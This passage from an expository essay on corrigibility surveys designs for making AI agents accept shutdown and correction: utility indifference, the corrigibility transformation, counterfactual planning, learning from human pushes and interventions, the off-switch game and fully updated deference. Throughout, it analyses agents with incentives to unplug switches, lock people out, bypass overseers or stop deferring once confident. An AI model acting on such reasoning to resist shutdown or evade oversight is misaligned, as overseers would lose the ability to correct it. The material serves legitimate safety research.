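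An agent with these beliefs would also accept a bet that pays 1 if the button stays up and costs 100 if it goes down. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* discusses a similar inefficiency in a design whose components plan using deliberately altered beliefs about the button. It suggests adding a component that has accurate beliefs and whose only goal is to make money on the agent's internal betting markets, which should make the agent's overall probabilities sensible again. It is still an open question whether that component would give the agent a new reason to interfere with the button.

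*Corrigibility Transformation* lists two further problems. The compensation depends on what the agent expects to achieve, so the agent gains by making itself overoptimistic shortly before a shutdown. The formula also does not discourage the agent from building other agents that resist being stopped.

### Paying for the action instead of the outcome

The method in *Corrigibility Transformation* tries to keep the benefits of indifference without these problems. It can start from almost any goal and proceeds as follows:

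1. The designer gives the agent a free way to refuse corrections. Every action $a$ now comes in two versions, $a_0$, which refuses any shutdown or change of goal that arrives, and $a_1$, which accepts it.
2. For each action, the agent estimates the total reward that the original goal $G$ would bring if it refused. This is $Q_G(s, a_0)$.
3. The agent receives that amount at once, whether it refuses or accepts, plus a small bonus $\delta$ if it accepts.

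The new reward is therefore

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \begin{cases} \delta & \text{if } i = 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } i = 0 \end{cases}$$

and the agent's discount factor is 0, so it considers only the immediate payment. It can still act with foresight, because the estimate $Q_G$ already includes later rewards.

Suppose again that the task is worth 10, that unplugging the off switch lowers the total by 1, and that the operator will stop the agent if possible. The bonus is 0.1.

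| Action | Value under the original goal | Value after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task, refuse the stop | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task, accept the stop | 0 | 10.1 |
| Unplug the switch, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch, accept | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the agent does the task and refuses to stop. If it couldn't refuse, it would unplug the switch. Because it can refuse without penalty, unplugging the switch would waste effort, and the bonus for accepting the stop then makes accepting better than refusing.

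*Corrigibility Transformation* proves that the new goal is corrigible in the sense that the agent's best actions would be the same if no correction could ever change its goal. Until a correction arrives, the agent also performs as well on the original task as it would with the original goal, provided that the world does not respond differently to agents with different goals. In practice, a network has to estimate $Q_G$. An inaccurate estimate may make the agent work poorly, but it doesn't weaken the reason to accept a correction, because the same estimate appears in the reward for both versions of an action.

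The immediate payment also deals with self-deception. The designer can pay the agent after it selects an action but before it carries the action out, so any resulting inflation of the agent's expectations or change to its goal comes too late to affect the payment. An extended version covers other agents that the agent might build. It lets the agent refuse corrections on their behalf too, and penalises it for building agents without the same property. This requires a definition of when one agent has created another, which the paper leaves to later research.

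One experiment tested a change of goal instead of a shutdown. In a small grid world, an agent earned rewards for picking ripe and unripe fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered a correction, after which it would pick only ripe fruit. The aim was for the agent to behave as if no correction could happen, and to accept one if it came. Agents trained with the transformed reward came closest to this. A large bonus for being corrected also did well overall, but agents trained with it often walked past ripe fruit right next to them to reach the supervised fruit and get corrected, as one would expect when the compensation is too generous.

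Like utility indifference, the transformation makes resistance a waste of effort but gives the switch no value. In the example, if unplugging the switch takes no effort, it is worth 10.1, the same as leaving the switch alone. If unplugging also saves energy worth 0.1, it is worth 10.2, and the agent prefers it. *Corrigibility Transformation* therefore advises designers to ensure that disrupting the means of correction leaves the agent worse off. The designer must also build an agent that can refuse a shutdown and then trust its training to keep it from doing so, which seems a lot to ask when the machine is dangerous. A corrigible agent may also do permanent damage before anyone corrects it.

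### Planning with a deliberately wrong self-model

Koen Holtman's *counterfactual planning* leaves the reward alone and changes the agent's model of itself. The agent has a real stop button, and its computer obeys it. But when the computer plans, it uses a model in which an imaginary computer ignores the button and keeps choosing the best action for ever. In a simplified form:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} \text{stop} & \text{if someone has pressed the button} \\ \arg\max_a Q_p(s_t, a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

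$$Q_p(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} L(s' \mid s, a)\, \max_{a'} Q_p(s', a')$$

Here $L$ is a learned model of the world outside the computer, and the maximum stands for the imaginary computer. In this model a press has no effect on later actions, so the agent calculates no benefit from preventing one. Q-learning solves the second equation in the long run, as a by-product of how it updates its ratings. Holtman instead adds the false assumption deliberately, where the designer can see it.

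This amounts to Langlois and Everitt's remedy for an agent that plans. $L$ includes a worn knee, which is outside the computer, so the robot plans around it, but the plan leaves out the stop mechanism, which is inside the computer. This division depends on where a change occurs, not on its purpose. If an operator limits the knee's torque in the motor's own electronics, $L$ will presumably learn the limit like any other weakness, and the robot will compensate for it.

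Holtman accepts that such an agent, like one with utility indifference, doesn't care what happens to its button, and he has proposed additions to counter this. The agent also doesn't prepare to be stopped. If it plans to open a valve now and close it ten seconds later, pressing the button in between leaves the valve open. One critic worried about much worse half-finished plans, and Holtman answered that his method does not aim to clean up after a button press that comes too late.

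The learned model $L$ might also reintroduce the real computer into its predictions. Suppose the robot stands still after every press in the training data. $L$ could then learn to predict the next state from what the real computer would do, ignoring the command under consideration. If it did this in every state, all commands would look equally good and the agent would freeze. If it gave half its weight to such predictions, the robot in the plan would lose control half the time after a press, and the agent would again have a reason to prevent presses.

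Holtman proposes testing $L$ on commands that the real computer would not give in that state, since a model that ignores the command should get those wrong. Random exploration during training can supply such cases. But after the button is pressed, the real computer only gives stop commands. To get data on what movement would do, someone would have to let the robot keep running with the button pressed, much as Orseau and Armstrong had to let some interruptions fail.

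Yudkowsky doubts that a deliberate error like this would last. He argues that it is easy to build a weak system that treats 2 + 2 as 5, but that the system will probably start to act as if the answer were 4 if it is made much more intelligent. He also expects that an error trained in safe situations will not carry over to dangerous ones. Holtman replies that the error in his design is far narrower than a mistake in arithmetic. The agent can learn how its own computer works, but the designer decides whether the planner uses that knowledge. This is a fair answer for a system that engineers assemble from a separate model and planner, but it is less convincing for a single large network that both predicts and chooses, because nobody can decide which of its knowledge it uses.

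### Finding the correction in the agent's world model

The designer must be able to identify a correction to leave it out of a plan or cancel its effect on value. Utility indifference needs an event called "press". The corrigibility transformation needs a part of the state that records whether a correction came through the proper channel. Counterfactual planning needs a boundary between the computer and everything else. In 2019, Holtman said he had proved a safety layer of this kind correct for a large set of non-hostile worlds. Yudkowsky called his claims very large and said he would be surprised if they held up.

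Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, suggested that Holtman's proofs cover agents whose concepts the designer already knows, and that nobody knows how to reliably pick out a particular concept in a world model the agent has learned. He asked how AIXI, if it received only a 0 or a 1 from the button, would distinguish worlds in which people are pressing the button from worlds in which a rock has fallen on it. Another reader added that a learned model might contain four unconnected ways to represent being turned off. The designer would have to find all four, and the agent could reinvent any that the designer deleted.

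In Holtman's design any press stops the agent, even one caused by a rock, because he expects an occasional accidental stop to do less harm than a learned classifier that fails in an emergency. Since the cause of a press doesn't matter, the designer only has to find a simple electrical signal in the model, which engineers already do routinely, rather than people's intentions. The designer writes by hand the part of the planning model that represents the computer and inserts $L$ as a sealed component, so no one has to search inside $L$. Holtman would then test the system thoroughly and keep its surroundings close to the test conditions, for instance by confining it to a factory.

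Turner objected that people might not survive testing a very capable system, and that nobody can stop the world from changing. Holtman conceded that some risk would remain and said he aimed to reduce it.

Holtman seems to have the stronger argument for a physical button with its own wire, but his answer is weaker where a stop has consequences outside the computer. In his own example, if $L$ predicts that pressing the button will set off explosives and destroy the agent's factory, the agent will have an incentive to prevent the press. He treats that prediction as a gross learning error, but milder predictions of this kind would be accurate. If technicians carry a stopped robot to a storeroom an hour's walk away, an accurate $L$ will include the walk back, so the robot saves an hour by avoiding the press. A hand-written model of the computer doesn't remove this delay, because the delay happens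 outside the computer.

Many corrections also involve no electrical signal, such as when people ask an agent to stop, retrain it, or just want it to behave differently. *Stop button* proposes that the agent simulate what would happen if the person did or did not want to press the button. It concedes that this works only if the agent's model has a separate variable for "human wants to press the button", which would presumably be much harder for a designer to locate than an electrical signal.

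Even with that variable, the agent might respond to the wrong thing. A critic of *Stop button* imagines an agent assembling a device that will kill everyone. The people watching want to shut the agent down, but it locks the doors to the button. Its calculation covers only wishes that the simulation imposes from outside, and these people want it to stop because they have seen what it is doing.

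## Treating a correction as evidence about the agent's own goals

If the agent in that critic's example took people's wish to stop it as evidence that it had the wrong goal, it would have a reason to unlock the doors. It would then suspect a malfunction in its goal, and a correction would help it find the error.

### Learning from a push

A robot arm is carrying a coffee mug high above a table, and a person who fears that the mug will fall and break pushes the arm down. Traditional controllers treat the push as a disturbance. They make the arm behave like a damped spring, which gives way to the person but always pulls back towards its plan:

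$$u_R = B(\dot{q}_R - \dot{q}) + K(q_R - q)$$

Here $u_R$ is the motor torque, $q$ and $q_R$ are the actual and planned joint positions, $K$ is the spring's stiffness and $B$ is its damping. Once the person lets go, the arm returns to its old path and carries the mug too high again.

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, kept this controller but let the push change the plan. Their robot scores a path $\xi$ by $\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)$, where $\Phi(\xi)$ lists features of the path, such as its height above the table, and $\theta$ gives each feature a weight. The person knows the right weights and the robot does not. Each push leads to three steps:

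1. The robot bends the rest of its planned path $\xi_R$ smoothly in the direction of the push. The result, $\xi_H$, is its guess at the path the person wants.
2. It compares the features of the two paths and changes its weights:

$$\hat{\theta}^{\,t+1} = \hat{\theta}^{\,t} + \alpha\left(\Phi(\xi_H^t) - \Phi(\xi_R^t)\right)$$

3. It plans a new path with the new weights and follows that path with the same springy controller.

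Suppose height starts with a weight of 0, the planned path has an average height of 50 cm, and the push indicates an average of 30 cm. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.01, the weight drops to −0.2. Higher paths now score lower, so the robot keeps the mug lower for the rest of the task.

The rule follows from an assumption about people, which is that they tend to push towards paths that score well on the true objective, but prefer not to push hard:

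$$P(\xi_H \mid \xi_R, \theta) \propto e^{\,\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi_H) - \lambda \lVert \xi_H - \xi_R \rVert^2}$$

The constant $\lambda$ represents how much people dislike the effort. To keep up with the person in real time, the robot tracks only its best estimate of the weights rather than the probability of every alternative.

Ten people with technical backgrounds tested the method on a seven-joint arm carrying a cup. The three tasks were to make the arm keep the cup upright, carry it closer to the table, and steer it around a laptop. Everyone tried each task twice with the learning robot and twice with the purely springy one. With the learning robot, they pushed less and for less time, and the arm came closer to the desired behaviour. All three differences were far larger than chance would explain. On a seven-point scale, the learning robot scored 5.1 for understanding what people wanted,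 and the other scored 1.7. The learning robot was no easier to predict, though, and one participant said that after a hard push it would sometimes "fall into another mode".

Bajcsy and colleagues simplified the problem in two ways. They chose the correct objective and showed participants the path it required, and they gave the robot the two features that mattered in each task. If someone pushes the arm for a reason that no feature describes, perhaps because the mug is dripping, the robot will attribute the push to the features it has and change the wrong weight. The rule also learns from every push, so the robot must already have classified the contact as intentional. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey and Bajcsy (2021) accept that people often push imprecisely and modify the method to reduce what the robot learns by accident.

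The walking robot could treat a limit on its knee in a similar way. If speed near people were one of its features, a limit that an operator set as someone approached could teach it to slow down near people. It would then have no reason to shift the load to its other legs. But if the operator had set the limit to protect the motor, the robot would learn the wrong lesson.

### Learning only to avoid interventions

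An emergency stop shows only that something was wrong, while a push also has a direction. The simplest way to learn from stops is to give the agent a reward of −1 whenever someone intervenes and 0 otherwise. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* tests this on a simulated lunar lander, with a supervisor program that stops the craft if it descends too fast near the ground. The lander could avoid stops by landing gently or by staying away from the ground. Trained with RLIF, an existing method that rewards only the avoidance of interventions, it learned to stay away.

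How well avoidance works depends on how much each stop reveals. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy avoids being stopped. But if the supervisor stops only one dangerous manoeuvre, many useless policies also avoid being stopped, and the reward does not distinguish them from good ones.

The proposed remedy, called RIFT, starts from a prior policy $\pi_0$ that already knows something about the task, for instance from imitating people. It then looks for a policy that avoids interventions while staying close to the prior:

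$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Bigl( -\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\pi(s_t) \,\|\, \pi_0(s_t)\bigr] \Bigr)\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the chance that an action leads to an intervention, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy departs from the prior, and $\omega$ sets the weight on that departure. Suppose a lander makes a single choice, and its prior policy lands gently 60% of the time, plunges 30% and hovers 10%. The supervisor always stops a plunge. With a small $\omega$, RIFT almost eliminates plunging and keeps the other two options at their old ratio of six to one, so the lander lands gently about 86% of the time. A method without a prior would not favor landing over hovering.

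In the simulations, RIFT learned to land, and it did better than RLIF in several other tasks, by the widest margin when stops revealed little and the prior was good. It also coped with late stops and random supervisor errors. One test shows that RIFT's knowledge of the task comes from the prior. When the prior had learned only from the intervention signal, it succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT hardly changed that. All the supervisors were programs, so the results don't show how RIFT would do with human supervisors.

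The lander also had no way to interfere with its supervisor. If it could, cutting the stop signal would be another way to prevent interventions. RIFT would make this unlikely if it never happened under the prior, but that protection would come from the prior, not from anything the agent learned from being stopped.

### How people decide when to correct

Methods that learn from corrections usually assume that people step in when the robot is about to make a mistake and otherwise leave it alone. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to each supervise 64 trials in which a robot arm had to place coloured shapes into matching holes. The arm's plan was right in 75% of trials for half of the participants and in 25% for the rest. The participants believed that the arm was learning from them, although it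 was following a script.

| | Arm with 75% good plans | Arm with 25% good plans |
|---|---|---|
| Bad plans that nobody corrected | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Good plans that someone corrected anyway | 9.8% | 2.0% |

The researchers had predicted the reverse, because they expected people to trust the better arm. They suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. The difference in timing also depended on how the arms moved. People corrected the better arm about 0.8 seconds earlier than the worse one when both took the shortest path, and 1.2 seconds earlier when both exaggerated their movements to show where they were going. Wang and colleagues report no such difference for movements that hid the destination.

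If people overlook some mistakes, a robot can't treat the absence of a correction as approval. Of the worse arm's 64 plans, 48 were bad. People missed about 5 of those and left nearly all 16 good plans alone, so roughly a quarter of the uncorrected plans were bad. The same calculation gives about 1% for the better arm. Wang and colleagues report the opposite ranking and warn against reading silence as approval of a highly capable robot, which is hard to reconcile with their own error rates. Under either ranking, a robot needs to know how good it is before it can interpret silence.

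The same person may also correct the same mistake at different times. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had two operators watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would step in. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings, and 13% of one operator's marks differed by more than 3.3 seconds. A robot that attributes each intervention to the action just before it will therefore often pick the wrong action. The *GAINS* method learns a range of possible outcomes for each action instead of an average, and prefers actions whose bad outcomes are mild. It succeeded at tasks 22% more often than RLIF. The method makes the robot even more cautious about triggering interventions, but attempting the task is still worthwhile because the robot gets a reward of 10 for completing it and loses only 1 for an intervention.

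People's corrections may be better evidence of where a robot needs help than of what it should do. In *When, Where, and What to Correct*, Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026) collected corrections to a humanoid robot's right arm as it stacked trays, inserted a marker into a groove and stacked cups. Their program used the corrections to learn when trouble was near and which joint movements people combined to fix it. It then found the adjustments by trial and error, with a reward for completing the task.

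| Successes in 12 trials | Original policy | Copying the corrections | Learning from the task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trays | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Marker | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Cups | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Copying a person's corrections made tray stacking worse than no correction. A person chooses a correction for the robot's current state, and the same movement may do harm in a slightly different state. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the copying program could move all seven joints freely while the other program kept to two or three directions. When Singh and colleagues gave the copying program the same restriction, it still made adjustments more than three times as large, but they don't report how often it succeeded.

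### The off-switch game

If people sometimes correct a robot by mistake, the robot has to decide when to accept their judgment. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this decision in a simple model. A robot wants to maximise the value of its actions for a person, but it is unsure what that value is. It can carry out its plan without consulting the person, propose the plan and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the robot's uncertainty as an opening move by Nature, which draws the plan's value at random and reveals it only to the person.

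Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$$

A perfect overseer allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. In general, its gain from deferring to a perfect overseer, compared with the better of its other two options, is

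$$\Delta = \min\bigl\{\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0) \,\bigr\}$$

where $U$ is the plan's value. In the example this is the smaller of 6 and 4. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. Utility indifference leaves an agent with no preference about its switch, but this robot would give up something to keep the switch working.

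The gain comes entirely from the overseer's judgment. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, whatever the plan was worth, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act. An overseer who errs at rate $e$ stops some good plans and allows some bad ones, so deferring is worth

$$0.6 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10\,e = 6 - 10e$$

With 10% errors, deferring is worth 5, and at $e = 0.4$ it is worth 2, the same as acting. More generally, if the plan is good with probability $p$ of at least one half, deferring is worth $10p - 10e$ and acting is worth $20p - 10$. Deferring is better when $e < 1 - p$, that is, when the overseer is wrong less often than the robot expects to be.

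An agent that is certain its plan is good expects 10 from acting and $10 - 10e$ from deferring to an overseer who errs with probability $e$. It therefore gains nothing by deferring to a perfect overseer and loses by deferring to any other. An agent that is 99% sure behaves almost the same way, deferring only to an overseer who errs less than 1% of the time. Deference becomes more attractive as the potential loss grows. If a bad plan loses 100 instead of 10, the agent that is 99% sure should defer to anyone who errs less than about 9% of the time.

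People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this by letting the person allow a plan with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where $e$ is now the mathematical constant and a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable person. With $\beta = 5$, the person wrongly stops a plan worth 10 about 12% of the time and a plan worth 1 about 45% of the time. If the robot's belief about $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its gain from deferring is

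$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here $\pi'$ is how steeply the person's approval rises with the plan's value, and $P(C)$ is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The $P(C)$ term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random, and the $\sigma^2$ term is what the person's judgment adds.

A robot with more doubt than its evidence warrants makes worse choices, so a designer should not simply make it as unsure as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra doubt did more harm when the robot had more options.

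### When the person's command is the error

By the same reasoning, a robot should sometimes overrule a person. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a large red off switch. Some assistive machines already act on this principle. Many people with severe paralysis steer a powered wheelchair by sipping and puffing on a straw, and the strength of each breath selects the command. Fatigue or saliva in the straw can easily turn one command into another.

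Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, describe a program that treats each command as evidence of what the user meant. If $a$ is the intended action, $\phi_i$ the breath the user meant to produce and $\phi_m$ the breath that the machine measured, then

$$p(a \mid \phi_m) \propto p(a) \sum_{\phi_i} p(\phi_m \mid \phi_i)\, p(\phi_i \mid a)$$

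Suppose a hard puff changes direction and a soft puff moves forward. At a corner, the program expects the user to want a change of direction with probability 0.98, but it measures a soft puff. If this user's hard puffs come out soft 20% of the time, and soft puffs come out soft 95% of the time, the probability that the user meant to change direction is

$$\frac{0.98 \times 0.2}{0.98 \times 0.2 + 0.02 \times 0.95} \approx 0.91$$

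When the program's confidence is high enough, it either blocks the command or replaces it with the one it infers. Ten people tried both versions in a simulated navigation task. They finished faster, succeeded more often and reported a lower workload when the program replaced commands. Blocking made them slower than having no help, because the program kept rejecting commands until they found the right one.

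In the study, each trial had a prescribed path and a known best sequence of commands, so any departure from that sequence was a mistake. A wheelchair user who decides at the corner to go straight is not making a mistake, but the program would turn the chair anyway. Gopinath and colleagues mention that the program replaces commands without the user's awareness, which would make the program's error harder to notice. An agent that expects its overseer to want the task finished could use the same formula to conclude that a "stop" was a slip. A sensible precaution would be to let the program reinterpret steering commands but never a command to stop.

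### Wrong models, longer games and private information

The off-switch result also requires the robot to have the right model of what people might want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) shows what can happen when a programmer gets that model wrong. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a person's goal from what the person does. In Carey's example, a robot can choose a safe option worth 1 or a risky option worth $2 - 52\theta$. Only the person knows whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50.

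In one robot out of ten, a programming error has turned the minus sign into a plus. This robot values the risky option at 2 or 54, depending on $\theta$, and both are better than the safe option and shutting down, which is worth 0. An order to shut down gives the robot evidence about $\theta$, but no value of $\theta$ would change its choice, so it ignores the order. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, the person loses 50.

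Carey then adds a hard-coded rule that the robot must obey a shutdown order. The person can now ask for the safe option and shut down any robot that does something else. This strategy brings an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot will still go for the risky option if it can get there by a route where shutdown orders don't work. A simple form of utility indifference also fails if this route brings even 0.01 extra reward.

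Defenders can reply that any method fails if programmers implement it wrongly, and that a robot with many possible reward models could treat a person's objection as evidence against the faulty one. Carey answers that a real system can't consider all possible values and worlds, so it has to approximate, and a person's objections can't correct an error that the approximations leave out. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. This seems right, because people most need a shutdown button when the other safeguards have failed.

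*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) mentions that later researchers have also questioned the assumptions that the game lasts one round and that the robot loses nothing by asking the person. Suppose the game has ten rounds and the person switches the robot off because its first plan is worth −10. The robot might have another plan worth +10, so it would rather stay on and propose that one next. A third reply, "wait", would help, because the person could then reject a plan without ending the game, and the robot could take "off" to mean that no other plan is worth proposing.

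The burden of answering questions is harder to remove. If answering a question reduces the value to the person by 5, deferring to a perfect overseer in the earlier example is worth 1, and the robot should act without asking. Few people would want a household robot that asks permission before lifting each cup. But a robot has to judge which actions are too minor to ask about, and one with mistaken goals may misjudge that too.

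Garber and colleagues themselves study what happens when the robot knows things that the person doesn't. In their example, an AI assistant writes a program to delete some files. The program is either "legacy" code or "modern" code, and the person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. All four combinations are equally likely. The assistant knows only the type of code, and the person knows only the version. Not running the program is worth 0, and running it is worth:

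| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best by saying yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of $(0 + 0 - 1 + 5)/4 = 1$. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to $(3 - 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75$. The best assistant therefore bypasses the person half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's goal.

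The assistant could instead tell the person which type of code it has written. The person would then approve only compatible programs, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant loses nothing by always deferring if it can communicate everything it has observed. But in some games, letting the assistant send only a limited message or giving the person more information makes the best assistant defer less often. An overseer could hardly absorb everything that a very capable system has observed, so partial communication is more realistic.

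### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection is about what happens as the agent learns. In the off-switch game, pressing the switch is the person's only way to reveal what they want. A real agent could also learn by watching people, reading what they write or asking them questions. Suppose the overseer errs 10% of the time, so deferring is worth 5. If the robot could instead disable the switch, study the person until it knew the plan's value, and carry out the plan only if it was good, it would expect 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this possibility as an important limitation of their model.

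Yudkowsky calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. People might tell an agent to let them shut it down because they know more about its true goal than it does. The agent can agree but still prefer to learn what they know before shutting down. Once it has learned everything it can from them, it has no reason to defer. If it is 99% sure that its plan is good and the overseer errs 5% of the time, acting has an expected value of 9.8, compared with 9.4 for deferring.

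One reply is that a good agent should behave this way. If it has really learned what people want, overruling a mistaken overseer gives them what they want, and the agent stops deferring only when deference is no longer useful. The disagreement is then about whether the learning procedure will arrive at the right values. But many researchers want corrigibility because they doubt that anyone will get that procedure right on the first attempt. Even if Carey's faulty robot learned $\theta$ perfectly, it would still choose the risky option.

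The reply is sound for an ideal learner, but accepting it for a flawed one means giving up the idea that uncertainty protects people from the flaw. Uncertainty may still help for a while, since an agent that defers early in its learning gives people time to notice that it is learning the wrong thing, as long as they notice before it becomes confident.

### The hard problem of corrigibility

Yudkowsky proposes aiming for an agent whose willingness to accept correction does not run out in this way. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes it as an agent that "reasons internally as if from the programmers' external perspective". Programmers regard a new AI system as incomplete and expect to have made mistakes that they will want to fix. They would also consider it dangerous for the system to do something drastic or unusual without asking. The agent should see itself the same way.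 If it calculates that some action would be enormously valuable, it should suspect the calculation and check with its programmers.

Suspecting a malfunction differs from being unsure which of several goals is right. An agent in the off-switch game uses its own probabilities to decide how much to doubt itself, and a defect in its design can distort those probabilities too. Suppose developers build 100 agents, each 99% sure its plan is good. Ninety are right to be that sure. The other ten have a defect they can't detect, and their plans are always bad. An overseer who errs 5% of the time reviews all the plans.

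An agent whose plan the overseer has just stopped can apply Bayes' rule to its own confidence:

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{stopped}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.05}{0.99 \times 0.05 + 0.01 \times 0.95} \approx 0.84$$

The stopped agent concludes that the overseer has probably made a mistake. But the developers, who can count the stops across all the agents, see that the overseer stops about 15 plans and that about 10 of those are bad. The agent should therefore assume that the stop was probably justified. It miscalculated because it took its own confidence as given, while the developers recognized that a defective agent would report the same confidence.

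Giving the agent the developers' figures would help in this example but would not solve the general problem, because the agent would still have to decide whether the figures apply to it, and a defect could affect that decision too. An agent might accept that one in ten agents is defective, yet find a convincing argument that it is one of the other nine. The problem is hard because the disposition to accept correction would have to persist despite errors in the same reasoning that supports it.

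Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 that describes the character and values it wants the model to have. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that training is imperfect and that a version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken views, possibly without knowing it. Anthropic therefore asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight during the current period of AI development, and generally to give this priority over its other values. Claude may disagree openly and decline to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not resist correction through deception or sabotage.

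The reason Anthropic gives is close to the programmers' perspective in Yudkowsky's problem, since Anthropic asks the model to regard itself as the product of a process that may have gone wrong. But Anthropic wants the priority on safety to hold without depending on Claude's reasoning from its other values or on its uncertainty about its own judgment. In the off-switch game, an agent that became sure of its plan would stop deferring, and Anthropic wants Claude to go on accepting correction even then. Anthropic thus answers the problem of fully updated deference by stipulating that Claude should keep deferring, much as a hard-coded rule would, except that training has to instil this priority. A training process that can leave a model with flawed values can also fail to teach it to put safety first.
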